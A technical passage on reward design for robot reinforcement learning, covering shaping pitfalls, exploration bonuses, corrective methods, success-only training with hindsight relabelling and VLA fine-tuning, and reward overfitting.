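A penalty of 1 per step is a common way to make a robot hurry. Suppose that falling costs 10 and ends the attempt, and that γ is 0.99. Falling at once has a return of −10. A task that takes ten steps costs 9.6 and one that takes eleven costs 10.5, so for any task longer than ten steps, the best policy is to fall over immediately unless success brings a bonus. The necessary bonus grows quickly with the length of the task:

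| Steps needed | Discounted cost of the steps | Bonus needed to beat falling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | None |
| 50 | 39.5 | More than 48 |
| 100 | 63.4 | More than 144 |
| 200 | 86.6 | More than 566 |

A bonus of 200 would make finishing a 100-step task the best policy, but the robot could still fail to learn it. Before its first success, the robot has experienced only that wandering for 100 steps lowers its return by 63 and that falling lowers it by 10. It would learn to fall early and keep doing so, even though finishing would give a higher return.

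A penalty of more than 100 for falling removes the robot's incentive to end the attempt by falling, without any bonus. With a penalty of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of step penalties adds up to −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100, so the robot can't avoid more than 100 in penalties by ending the attempt.

Survival bonuses have the opposite effect. If the robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright and success ends the attempt, staying upright forever is worth 100. Finishing now is better only if the bonus for success exceeds 99. Parr describes a version of the bicycle problem in which the agent is rewarded for balancing. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to keep circling.

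Both cases amount to adding a constant to every reward. This doesn't change the optimal policy if attempts never end or all last equally long, because every policy then receives the same extra amount. If the robot can affect when an attempt ends, a positive constant favours longer attempts and a negative constant favours shorter ones.

### Potential left over at the end

Potential-based shaping can also change the best policy if an attempt ends in a state whose potential isn't zero. The telescoping sum then leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which the robot can affect by choosing where the attempt ends (Grześ, *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, 2017).

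Suppose a robot's current state has a potential of 0 and γ is 0.9. One move leads to a goal with a reward of 1 and a potential of 0, and another leads to a dead end with no reward but a potential of 2. With shaping, the robot receives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for entering the dead end and only 1 for reaching the goal, so the dead end becomes the better choice. This can easily happen if the designer sets the potential to zero at the goal but forgets that a fall or a jammed gripper also ends the attempt.

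Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last move. That doesn't work, because the same problem can occur one move earlier. Suppose the robot has to pass through one more state before either ending, and this state has a potential of 2 on the route to the dead end and 0 on the route to the goal. Without a final shaping reward, the route to the dead end earns 1.8 and then nothing, while the route to the goal earns nothing and then 1, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, so the dead end still has the higher return. If the dead end instead has a potential of zero, the move into it earns 0 − 2 = −2, which cancels the 1.8 exactly after discounting.

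Time limits count as endings too. A robot with a potential of 0.9 might have one step left, in which it can either stay put or try a final move. Success pays 1, and failure leaves the robot at a potential of 0. Staying put preserves 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89 with the usual γ of 0.99, so the final move is worthwhile only if it works more than 89% of the time. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit makes any chance of success worth taking. The same state can keep its normal potential in attempts that continue past it. (Some programs treat a time limit as an interruption and estimate what the robot would have earned afterwards. They should keep the potential, because that estimate already includes its later loss.)

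Bahrpeyma warns that a learned potential won't become zero by itself at the end of an attempt, so the program has to set it to zero. Giving every ending the same non-zero potential preserves the optimal policy only without discounting. With discounting, that potential acts as a bonus or penalty whose size depends on when the robot ends the attempt.

Teams of robots have the same problem. In one of Grześ's examples, two agents play a two-step game with final rewards of 10, 9 or −10. Without shaping, no pair of strategies that leads to −10 is stable, because one agent can do better by changing its first move. With shaping, such a pair becomes stable if the final state with −10 has a large enough potential.

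### A missing or mismatched discount factor

Many programs leave γ out of the shaping reward and use Φ(next) − Φ(current). Parr notes that practitioners sometimes skip it, and Jeon and colleagues did so for their humanoid. Adding and subtracting γΦ(next) shows what this changes:

Φ(next) − Φ(current) = [γΦ(next) − Φ(current)] + (1 − γ)Φ(next)

The part in square brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policy. The remainder is direct shaping, a reward at every step for being in a state with a high potential. With γ = 0.99, this reward is one hundredth of the potential.

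The robot that hovers beside its goal at a potential of 0.5 collects a remainder of 0.005 per step, or 0.5 in total over an endless attempt. Finishing earns 10, so leaving out the discount factor does no harm here.

The loss from leaving out γ is also bounded. Over a whole attempt, the discounted remainders add up to a weighted average of the potentials along the way, with the potential counted as zero after the attempt ends. This average lies between the smallest and largest potentials, so leaving out γ can reduce the robot's task return by at most the difference between them. If potentials run from 0 to 0.5 and the reward for success is 10, the loss is at most 0.5, which is small by comparison.

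The limit is less reassuring when the reward for success is 1 and potentials rise to 0.9, as they often do with learned progress scores. Suppose the robot is in a state with a potential of 0.9 and can finish only by taking a 20-step detour through states with a potential of 0. At the start of the detour, the reward for success is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. Staying put is worth 0.9, so the robot gets a higher return by staying.

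A mismatch between the shaping formula's discount factor and the algorithm's can be worse. If the formula uses 0.99 and somebody lowers the algorithm's discount factor to 0.95, the remainder becomes 0.04Φ per step. If the formula uses 0.95 and the algorithm uses 0.99, the remainder is −0.04Φ per step, which penalises the robot for being in promising states by up to four times their potential over an endless attempt. The safest remedy is to have the program read both values from the same setting.

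### Advice about actions

Designers often find it easier to say what a robot should do in a situation than to score the situation, but potentials are awkward for expressing advice about actions. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. Ignoring discounting, moving from one state to the other earns a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0, so the robot gets no encouragement to take the action.

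Adding advice directly to the reward can change the best policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues give an example from cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to balance a pole. Their advice was to push the cart in the direction the pole leans. A cart that keeps the pole perfectly upright earns no reward for following this advice, so it scores lower than a cart that lets the pole wobble forever.

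They therefore tried to convert arbitrary advice into potential-based form. Their method learns a second set of value estimates, Φ(s, a), using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. It then uses these estimates as a potential that depends on both state and action. Once the estimates have settled, on average

Φ(current state, action) = −advice + γΦ(next state, next action)

and rearranging this gives

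γΦ(next state, next action) − Φ(current state, action) = advice

So the shaping reward reproduces the advice. This is suspicious, because adding the same advice directly changed the optimal policy.

An ordinary potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, but a potential that also depends on the action lowers each value by a different amount. The robot therefore has to add the right amount back to each value before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues derived in 2015 that this amount was the potential at the start of training, so no correction seemed necessary if all the potentials started at zero.

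In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues found the error. The initial potential is the right correction only at the first step. After that, the robot has to add the current potential, which has moved away from zero.

They demonstrated the error on a grid of four squares, with a discount factor of 0.3. Reaching the goal earned 1, and a deliberately bad expert gave a reward of 1 for moving away from it. An agent next to the goal can enter it and earn 1. It can also keep stepping away and coming back, which earns 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10 from the expert's advice. With the 2015 method, the agent never settled on the shortest route, even when it explored more, but with the correction it did. The original experiments hadn't revealed the error because they used good advice.

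However, the corrected method learned more slowly with good advice than an agent did with none. The potential becomes more negative during training, so the robot adds back a more negative number than the one the program used for the shaping reward. The difference penalises the actions the expert recommended.

### Exploration bonuses

An exploration bonus rewards a robot for reaching unfamiliar states. It requires no knowledge of the task, which makes it attractive when success is rare. The bonus is supposed to disappear as the robot becomes familiar with its surroundings, but it persists in some surroundings because they never become familiar.

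The standard example of an exploration bonus changing the optimal policy is a television that shows random noise. Every image is new, so a robot in front of the screen can collect bonuses forever. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, watching has a discounted return of 10, which exceeds a reward of 1 for finishing a task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where agents with an exploration bonus tend to seek out danger, a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls".

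By contrast, suppose the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. After 10,000 visits it has fallen to 0.01, and staying in that state is worth less than 1. Such a bonus can mislead the robot for a long time but not permanently. Bahrpeyma describes a more general result by Lidayan and colleagues. If the bonus is the change in a potential that only grows during training and has an upper limit, the loss in task return eventually falls below any chosen threshold. The share of a building that a robot has mapped would be one such potential.

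### New potentials on old data

When the potential changes during training, a program that updates only the arrival half of a stored shaping reward can make the wrong behaviour look best. Suppose the hovering robot stored a step when its state's potential was 0.5, and the potential has since risen to 0.7. Updating only the arrival half gives

0.99 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.193

If the algorithm learns from many such steps, hovering forever appears to be worth 19.3, while entering the goal still earns 9.5. With both halves updated, a step of hovering has a shaping reward of −0.007, and entering the goal is better again.

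This error is temporary if the potential stabilises, because new experience gradually replaces the mismatched data. It can last throughout training if a network keeps raising the potential. Recording the potential's version number with each stored step would make the error easier to find.

### Four repairs

Several methods try to keep the benefits of an arbitrary shaping reward while restoring the original best policy. Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy invariant explicit shaping, or PIES, after finding the error in the advice method. PIES leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns one set of values from the task and another from the advice, and chooses the action with the highest

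task value + ξ × advice value

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, so the advice has no influence by the end.

In experiments on grids and cart-pole, PIES sped up learning with good advice and, on the smallest grid, still found the best policy with bad advice. But the experimenters chose how fast to fade the advice partly according to its quality. On the smallest grid, the advice's weight, ξ, reached zero after about 50 attempts with the good advice and about five with the bad. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't make that choice in advance.

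Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, introduced PBIM, which stands for potential-based intrinsic motivation. The agent keeps its exploration bonuses until the last step of the attempt, when the program takes them all back, adjusted for discounting. The adjustment can become enormous. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.01 at every step before the last, the amounts are:

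| Length of the attempt | Sum of the bonuses | Deduction at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 steps | 10 | 23,000 |

When Forbes, Wang and colleagues tried potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) on the long episodes of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never scored a point. Robot episodes can also be long, since a robot that makes 50 decisions per second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds.

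Generalized reward matching (GRM) instead subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. With a delay of one step, a bonus of 1 is followed by a deduction of about 1.01, so the deductions stay small. A delay as long as the attempt makes GRM the same as PBIM, and a delay of zero cancels the bonus immediately. In Montezuma's Revenge, a delay of one step worked best, but the agent still scored lower than with the uncorrected bonus.

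Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) corrects bonuses using two critics, one that estimates task returns and one that estimates bonus returns. For example, if the current policy's action is worth 5 on the task and earns no bonuses, an alternative worth 4 on the task and 3 in bonuses would look better, with a total of 7. ADOPS reduces the alternative's bonus by slightly more than 2, which brings its total just below 5. If an action is at least as good for the task as the current policy, ADOPS raises its bonus where necessary so that it doesn't look worse.

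The correction depends on how accurate the critics are, and early in training, an agent that has never received a task reward has little basis for judging which actions are worse. Forbes, Wang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that phases the correction in gradually. It scored highest of all the methods they compared and beat the uncorrected bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038). PIES did well at first, but its performance fell sharply as the bonus faded to zero halfway through training, and it did not recover.

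| Repair | Conditions for its guarantee | Where its developers or Forbes, Wang and colleagues tested it |
|---|---|---|
| PIES | The advice fades to zero with enough training left to find the best policy | Grids, cart-pole and Montezuma's Revenge |
| PBIM | Attempts end, and no bonus depends on later actions | Grids, cliff walking and Montezuma's Revenge |
| GRM | Attempts end, no bonus depends on later actions, and the program takes back each bonus exactly once | Grids, cliff walking and Montezuma's Revenge |
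| ADOPS | The critics are accurate, and training settles on a policy that no single change of action would improve | Montezuma's Revenge |

None of these experiments used a robot arm or a walking robot, even in simulation. Cart-pole is the closest, and it has only two actions. Ordinary potentials have much better support, including experiments on real Franka arms. Of the four repairs, PIES most resembles robot builders' existing practice of reducing a dense reward's weight during training. The fall in performance in Montezuma's Revenge is a reason to check that the robot can succeed without the extra reward before removing it completely.

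### When a different best policy helps

The repairs are based on the assumption that the reward should have the same best policy as the task. Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry-and-thirsty creature did better with a small penalty for thirst, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. In 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis extended the argument, claiming that well-designed rewards can make up for an agent's limited computation. An agent that never reaches the best policy may do better with a reward suited to its limits than with one whose best policy exactly matches the task's.

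A potential is sometimes enough to help a limited learner. If a robot plans only a few steps ahead, a good potential can give it information about rewards beyond those steps without changing the best policy. The argument for changing the best policy is stronger when the robot can't carry out that policy reliably.

For example, suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a tabletop. The route along the edge takes 11 steps and a route further in takes 15. Each step costs 1 and falling off costs 100. While it learns, the robot takes a random action 10% of the time, and a quarter of those actions would send it over the edge, so each step along the edge carries a 2.5% risk. With Q-learning, which estimates values as if the robot will act perfectly from then on, the robot comes to prefer the edge:

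| Route | Q-learning's estimate | Average return with random actions | Q-learning's estimate with a penalty of 0.5 per step beside the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −11 | −34 | −16.5 |
| Further in | −15 | −15 | −15 |

Without the penalty, the robot falls off in about 24% of its attempts. No potential would correct this permanently, because Q-learning would still eventually learn the route along the edge. The direct penalty changes the optimal policy to the inner route and raises the robot's average task return from −34 to −15. These figures leave out discounting and the small detours that random actions cause.

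But if the finished robot stops taking random actions, the edge route becomes safe and the robot scores four points fewer per crossing because of the penalty. So the argument from limited learners holds only while the limitation lasts. Some limitations, such as a blurry camera or an imprecise motor, are permanent. Others disappear with more training data or a better algorithm, and a reward designed around them then keeps the robot from performing as well as it could.

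The designer also needs evidence that the altered reward helps. Singh and colleagues could compare thousands of reward functions in their simulation, but someone with a real robot may be able to test only a few. If none of them clearly improves the task metric, potential-based shaping is the safer choice. The designer has to repeat the comparison when the algorithm or the robot changes, because the limitation that justified the altered reward may no longer exist.

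## Learning from success alone

Designers can also leave the reward at 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and make success easier to reach. They can change the goal used to score a failed attempt, the state where attempts begin, the actions the robot may take or, most often now, the policy it starts with. These methods keep the task fidelity of a success-only reward and are meant to make up for its poor optimisability.

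### Hindsight relabelling

Suppose an arm has to push a box to a mark on a table, and the box ends up 20 cm to the left of it. With a success-only reward, the arm learns almost nothing from this attempt. But the same movements would have been a success if the mark had been 20 cm further left. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, turned this idea into a method called HER:

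1. The policy receives the goal as an input, along with the positions of the arm and the box.
2. The arm attempts a goal. The program stores every step with its reward, which is 0 if the box is close enough to the goal and −1 otherwise.
3. The program stores the same steps again with another goal, such as the place where the box ended up, and recalculates the rewards.
4. The learning algorithm trains on both versions. It has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions chosen for a different purpose.

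The first test of HER used a row of bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is to match a random target row. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion possible patterns, and an attempt visits about 40 of them. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits, and the same algorithm with HER solved it for 50.

They then trained a simulated arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. Their standard algorithm, DDPG, solved none of these tasks without HER and all three almost perfectly with it. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight positions that the object reached later in the same attempt. On a real arm, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise in the box's position.

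Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the success reward with several distance-based rewards, but neither DDPG nor HER solved any of the tasks with them. One reason they suggest is that minimising distance isn't the same as having the box within a set radius of the goal at the end. Another is that distance rewards penalise clumsy early pushes, and some of their arms learned not to touch the box.

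A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the box is 20 cm from the mark, and an untrained arm's pushes are equally likely to move it 5 cm closer or 5 cm further away. The best distance reward they tried was a penalty equal to the squared distance. With distances in metres, the penalty is 0.04 per step if the arm leaves the box alone. After a push, it is either 0.0225 or 0.0625, which averages 0.0425, so the arm does better by keeping still. The success-only reward gives no extra penalty for a bad push.

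The distance rewards in this comparison replaced the success reward, so the result doesn't show that sparse rewards are better than shaping in general. Selder and colleagues' simulated arm needed both a distance reward and a completion bonus to press the right button.

HER also needs a program that can check any goal, not just the intended one. That is easy when the goal is a box's position in a simulator, but it is less clear what goal a robot has achieved when it leaves a shirt crumpled. And if the arm never touches the box, the relabelled goal is the box's starting position, so doing nothing counts as success.

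### Demonstrations and easier starting states

Lifting has exactly this problem, because an arm that has never grasped the box has no experience of the box in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first couldn't train the lifting task at all. They got it to work by recording one state in which the arm already held the box and starting half of the attempts there. (They later found that it was enough to put some of the goals on the table.)

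*Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) left out these helpful starts, and without them HER alone always failed at lifting. The paper's method, which combines HER with demonstrations, did far better under the same sparse reward. Demonstrations make exploration easier by giving the algorithm examples of success before the robot has produced any. However, they require someone who can perform the task with the robot's body or write a controller that can.

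Easier starting states can replace stage rewards. Suppose the ten-stage robot, which passes each stage 30% of the time, starts just before the last stage. It needs about 333 attempts to collect 100 successes. The designer then moves the start back by one stage, and repeats this until the robot starts at the beginning. The total is about 3,300 attempts, the same as with a reward for every stage, but the robot receives a reward only for finishing.

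The designer must be able to put the robot into these states, which is simple in a simulator but often laborious on hardware. The states must also resemble those the robot will reach by itself. If every practice grasp starts with the gripper centred, the robot may fail when the gripper arrives a centimetre to one side.

### Limits in place of penalties

With a weighted penalty for collisions, a robot may still collide with things if doing so earns more reward overall. A limit rules out such behaviour, and the simplest way to impose one is to end the attempt with a reward of 0 whenever the robot breaks it, for example by pressing too hard. Ignoring discounting, the best policy is then the one most likely to succeed within the limit, and there is no penalty weight to tune. The robot also can't gain by ending attempts early, because a success-only reward has no penalties to avoid. But a strict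 limit can make exploration harder, because an untrained robot that breaks it in nearly every attempt will hardly ever succeed.

A safety filter corrects the unsafe action and lets the attempt continue. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used filters based on control barrier functions. The designer defines a function h that is positive when the robot is safe, such as its distance from an obstacle, and the filter enforces

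rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. With α = 2 per second, a robot half a metre from an obstacle may approach it at up to 1 m/s, and a robot 10 cm away at up to 0.2 m/s. If the policy requests 1.5 m/s at half a metre, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. It doesn't alter sideways movement or retreat.

Yang and colleagues used the filter only during training, because noisy sensors make it hard to run on a real humanoid. They also kept a penalty for requesting unsafe actions. In a simulated navigation task, they tested the two parts separately in 1,000 random environments:

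| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The filter can replace the penalty if it stays on. When the filter was removed, the policy trained with it alone did worse than one with no safety training, probably because its training never included the result of driving into an obstacle. Nearly all the safety of policies run without the filter comes from the penalty. However, training with both the filter and the penalty held up better than training with the penalty alone when the researchers added noise to the robot's movements (91.7% against 87.6%).

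The penalty is also large. At its weight of 100, the request for 1.5 m/s would reduce the reward by about 113, while a step of progress towards the goal adds at most 20. So this method adds a limit to a shaped reward, and the designer still has to choose the weights.

They then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid with both parts and ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when following its speed command would have caused a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 cm high, where the ordinary policy caught its feet. The method makes choosing penalties somewhat easier, but it requires a formula for the distance to danger and a simple model of how the robot's actions change that distance.

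### Imitation first, then practice

In current practice, the most important aid is a policy that already succeeds some of the time. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. The network first learns to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. The robot then practises, and reinforcement learning improves the policy using success as the reward. Imitation removes most of the need for exploration, and the success reward trains the policy to complete the task, which copying actions closely does not guarantee.

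Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FetchMan*, trained a G1 humanoid by imitation to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. A scripted controller with access to the simulator's exact values produced 150,000 demonstrations, each in its own simulated scene. The policy succeeded 40% of the time after imitating 5,000 of them and 67% after imitating 50,000, but using all 150,000 brought no further improvement. The researchers attribute this to the controller's internal record of whether it is reaching, closing the gripper or lifting. The policy can't see that record and has to guess from the images when to switch, so it often grasped while the bowl was still out of reach.

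In the second stage, the robot made eight attempts from exactly the same starting state, with random noise in its actions to make them differ. Each attempt earned 1 for picking up the bowl and 0 otherwise. The algorithm, Flow-GRPO, then compared each reward with its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm makes the actions from successful attempts more likely and those from failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts end the same way, the program discards the group because there is nothing to compare.

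This raised success from 67% to 83% in simulation. In unseen real rooms, success rose from 17 to 22 of 30 attempts without any training on real data, though a difference of five attempts could easily be partly luck. The simulated result is more reliable, although the researchers chose the best version of the policy using the same 100 starts they tested it on. When the robot started beside the bowl, its success at grasping hardly changed. It had mainly learned to keep walking until the bowl was within reach.

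The eight identical starts are practically free in a simulator and, as Rayyan and colleagues point out, infeasible in the real world.

### Practising only the difficult parts

On real hardware, a long task wastes practice time. If the robot passes each of three stages half the time, only one attempt in four even reaches the last one. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, therefore let the robot practise only the stages where it often fails. Their method, PARTS, works as follows:

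1. A VLA learns the whole task from demonstrations. A person watches it and identifies the stages that cause most failures.
2. For each of these stages, a small network learns to make limited corrections to the VLA's actions. Its reward is 1 if that stage succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The VLA itself stays unchanged and performs the rest of the task.

The practised stages last 3 to 15 seconds, compared with 20 to 120 seconds for the full tasks. The robot already passed these stages more than a quarter of the time before practice. With 29 minutes of practice, a Franka arm went from 10 to 19 successes in 20 attempts at moving a cable from one router to another. Of three other methods given the same robot time, the best reached 14. Another fell to 4, apparently because it updated the whole VLA using rare full-task successes and damaged skills that already worked. In a brick-sorting task, 17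 minutes of practice raised the share of bricks sorted in time from 54% to 82%, and the success rate for putting earbuds in their case quadrupled.

Rewarding each difficult stage partly brings back stage rewards, and it could also bring back the problem of Popov and colleagues' arm, which learned a grip that was useless for stacking. Su and colleagues deal with this through how they define success. Opening the earbud case counts only if the robot also holds it at a suitable angle for the earbuds. Grasping a brick counts only if the brick rises at least 5 cm and stays in the gripper for a second, and the wrist camera has to confirm it, so flipping a brick over on the table would not count.

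Convenient starting states also caused problems for this method. To save time, the earbud robot retried each insertion from nearly the same position, so its corrections could fail when the earlier stages left the case at a slightly different angle. Su and colleagues periodically retrained the small networks from scratch on all the successful attempts and a sample of the failed ones, and success was lower without this step.

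### How a value function makes the signal dense

A single reward at the end doesn't have to mean a single piece of feedback. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, fine-tune VLAs in simulation with a success reward and a critic. After each short sequence of actions, the algorithm calculates

reward + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

where V is the critic's estimate of the return. This is the same expression as a task reward with potential-based shaping, with V as the potential. If the reward is 1 for success and there is no discounting, V is the estimated chance of success. Suppose it starts at 0.5 in an attempt to put a cup on a shelf:

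| Event | New estimate | Reward | Signal to the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gripper reaches the cup | 0.6 | 0 | +0.1 |
| It grasps the cup | 0.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| The cup slips out | 0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| It grasps the cup again | 0.8 | 0 | +0.5 |
| The cup is on the shelf | – | 1 | +0.2 |

The learner gets feedback on every event without anyone having defined progress. As with any potential, the rewards for dropping the cup and picking it up again add up to zero. An inaccurate critic can misdirect learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

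*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) proves that labels at the end of attempts are enough to learn these probabilities, given ideal data and training. The proof uses the fact that a correct estimate doesn't change on average from one step to the next. For example, if the chance of success is 0.6 now and will be either 0.8 or 0.3 after the next step, it must rise to 0.8 with probability 0.6 for the average to stay at 0.6. A network can therefore learn the last estimate from the label, the estimate before it from the last one, and so on back to the start. The method needs failures as well as successes, but no demonstrations.

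They then base the reward on the estimate p. A reward of p at every step would favour long attempts, so they use p − 1, which is never positive. This is direct shaping again, and it could favour quick failures in tasks where a failure ends the attempt. Using p as a potential would avoid both problems. On real robots, success rose by 20–26% over the imitated policies when they kept updating the estimates during practice.

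Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, estimate the remaining time instead. Their method, RECAP, comes from the company Physical Intelligence and uses the same reward for every task: −1 per step, 0 at a successful finish and a large penalty for failure. The value of a state is then minus the number of steps the robot still needs, or a very low number if it is likely to fail. Suppose the robot is 100 steps from folding a shirt. If it seems to be 30 steps away after another 50 steps, the advantage of what it did is

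−50 − 30 + 100 = 20

so it has gained 20 steps. If the shirt has slipped and the robot is 90 steps away, the advantage is −40.

RECAP turns each advantage into a positive or negative label and trains the VLA on all the recorded actions with their labels. The trained robot always runs with the label set to positive. People judge whether each attempt succeeded. They can also take over to correct a mistake, and RECAP labels their actions positive.

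After this practice, the robots completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour, and their failure rate fell by about half. In one experiment without human corrections, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

### Whether pretraining makes shaping unnecessary

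The strongest evidence that robots can learn from success alone comes from policies that start with very few demonstrations. In *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025), a policy that had imitated one demonstration per task improved its success rate from 17.3% to 91.7% when trained with a reward for the outcome alone. Imitating the full set of demonstrations gave only 86.5%.

Dense rewards can still help. *PF-RL* (2026) gave a VLA feedback on its progress and reached 99.1% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated arm tasks, 2 percentage points above a comparable method without that feedback. This small gain eliminated about two thirds of the comparable method's failures.

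The claim breaks down if the starting policy never succeeds. The arithmetic of FetchMan's groups shows how quickly the signal disappears, assuming every attempt has the same chance of success:

| Chance of success | Groups of eight with both outcomes | Useful groups in an update of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 98% | 31 |
| 5% | 34% | 11 |
| 1% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.3 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 |

A value function doesn't help here, because it learns only from failures and so predicts failure everywhere. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) showed this outside robotics, with a model solving path-finding problems. Four methods learned nothing when the model never succeeded at the start, but all four worked when its initial success rate was about 20%. Two of them estimated progress at intermediate steps from how often attempts continued from those steps succeeded, so when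 the model never succeeded, every estimate was zero. A hand-written distance reward avoids this problem because it rises as the gripper approaches the cup, even if no attempt has ever succeeded.

*RoboHarness-RL* (2026) seems to contradict this. It trained a vision-language model to control robots on many tasks at once, and the model then solved, at least once each, nine tasks on which the imitated policy had no successes. Practice on other tasks may have helped the model with these nine. A test score of zero also doesn't prove that success is impossible, since a policy that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row.

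The average success rate is not a sufficient guide either. When Rayyan and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to the policy trained on 5,000 demonstrations, its success rate started at 40% and never exceeded 42%. They attribute this to groups in which every attempt failed. According to the table, such groups would be rare if the policy had a 40% chance in every scene, so their explanation holds only if the policy succeeds often in some scenes and almost never in others. Another version of FetchMan, which was trained to pick up many kinds of objects, had imitated 350,000 demonstrations and used twice as many groups per update. It also started at about 40% but reached 62%. Designers should therefore check success separately for each kind of scene and task. On LIBERO, Chen and colleagues needed at least 40 demonstrations for every subtask to have some initial success.

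Even the systems that start well involve some shaping. The G1 in FetchMan has a success-only reward, but a separate controller, SONIC, moves its legs and keeps it balanced. SONIC learned by tracking motions, and motion tracking usually uses dense imitation rewards.

RECAP's step penalty partly defines the task, since Amin and colleagues also judge their robots by completed tasks per hour. But the designer still has to choose the penalty for failure, which determines how much extra risk the robot should take to finish sooner. Their robots act 50 times a second, so a way of folding that is ten seconds faster saves 500 steps. If the failure penalty is 10,000, the faster way has the higher return as long as it raises the chance of failure by less than about five percentage points. If the penalty is 100,000, the limit is about half a percentage point.

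## Searching for a reward function

The first version of a reward rarely works, so designers search for a better one by repeatedly training a policy, watching it and adjusting the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records a joking name for this process, "graduate student descent". When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function.

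A designer who keeps adjusting the reward until one algorithm behaves well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely. A reward is overfitted if it performs better than another reward in the setting where the designer tested it but worse across a wider range of settings.

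### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues measured this on a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's grid with the hungry and thirsty creature. They trained Q-learning ten times with each of 5,196 rewards of the same four-number form, and ranked the rewards by how many steps the creature spent not hungry. Then they changed one setting and ranked the rewards again.

They compared two rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts pairs in the same way as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

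| Setting changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

A tau of 0.07 means that if one reward is better than another at a discount factor of 0.99, it is also better at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. One reward gave 0.1 when the creature was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With this reward, the creature was not hungry for about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps at a discount factor of 0.8, compared with about 13,000 at 0.99.

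Neural networks take longer to train, so the comparison between algorithms used only 107 rewards, all written by people. For five of the six pairs of algorithms, tau was between −0.08 and 0.13. For the sixth, PPO and a similar algorithm, A2C, it was 0.25. The best reward for both PPO and A2C was the task metric itself.

Some of this disagreement is probably chance, since an average of ten noisy runs can put two similar rewards in the wrong order. In the most extreme case, one reward gave 232,055 steps without hunger with an algorithm called DDQN and only 107 with A2C. When Booth and colleagues trained it another 30 times with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the gap nearly halved but was still large.

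Reward tuning complicates research on learning algorithms. Suppose a team tunes a reward with its complete algorithm, then removes one component and sees performance drop. The component may be useful, or the reward may just suit the complete algorithm.

### Grading states instead of adding up rewards

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the creature. Most were PhD students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. All but one shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

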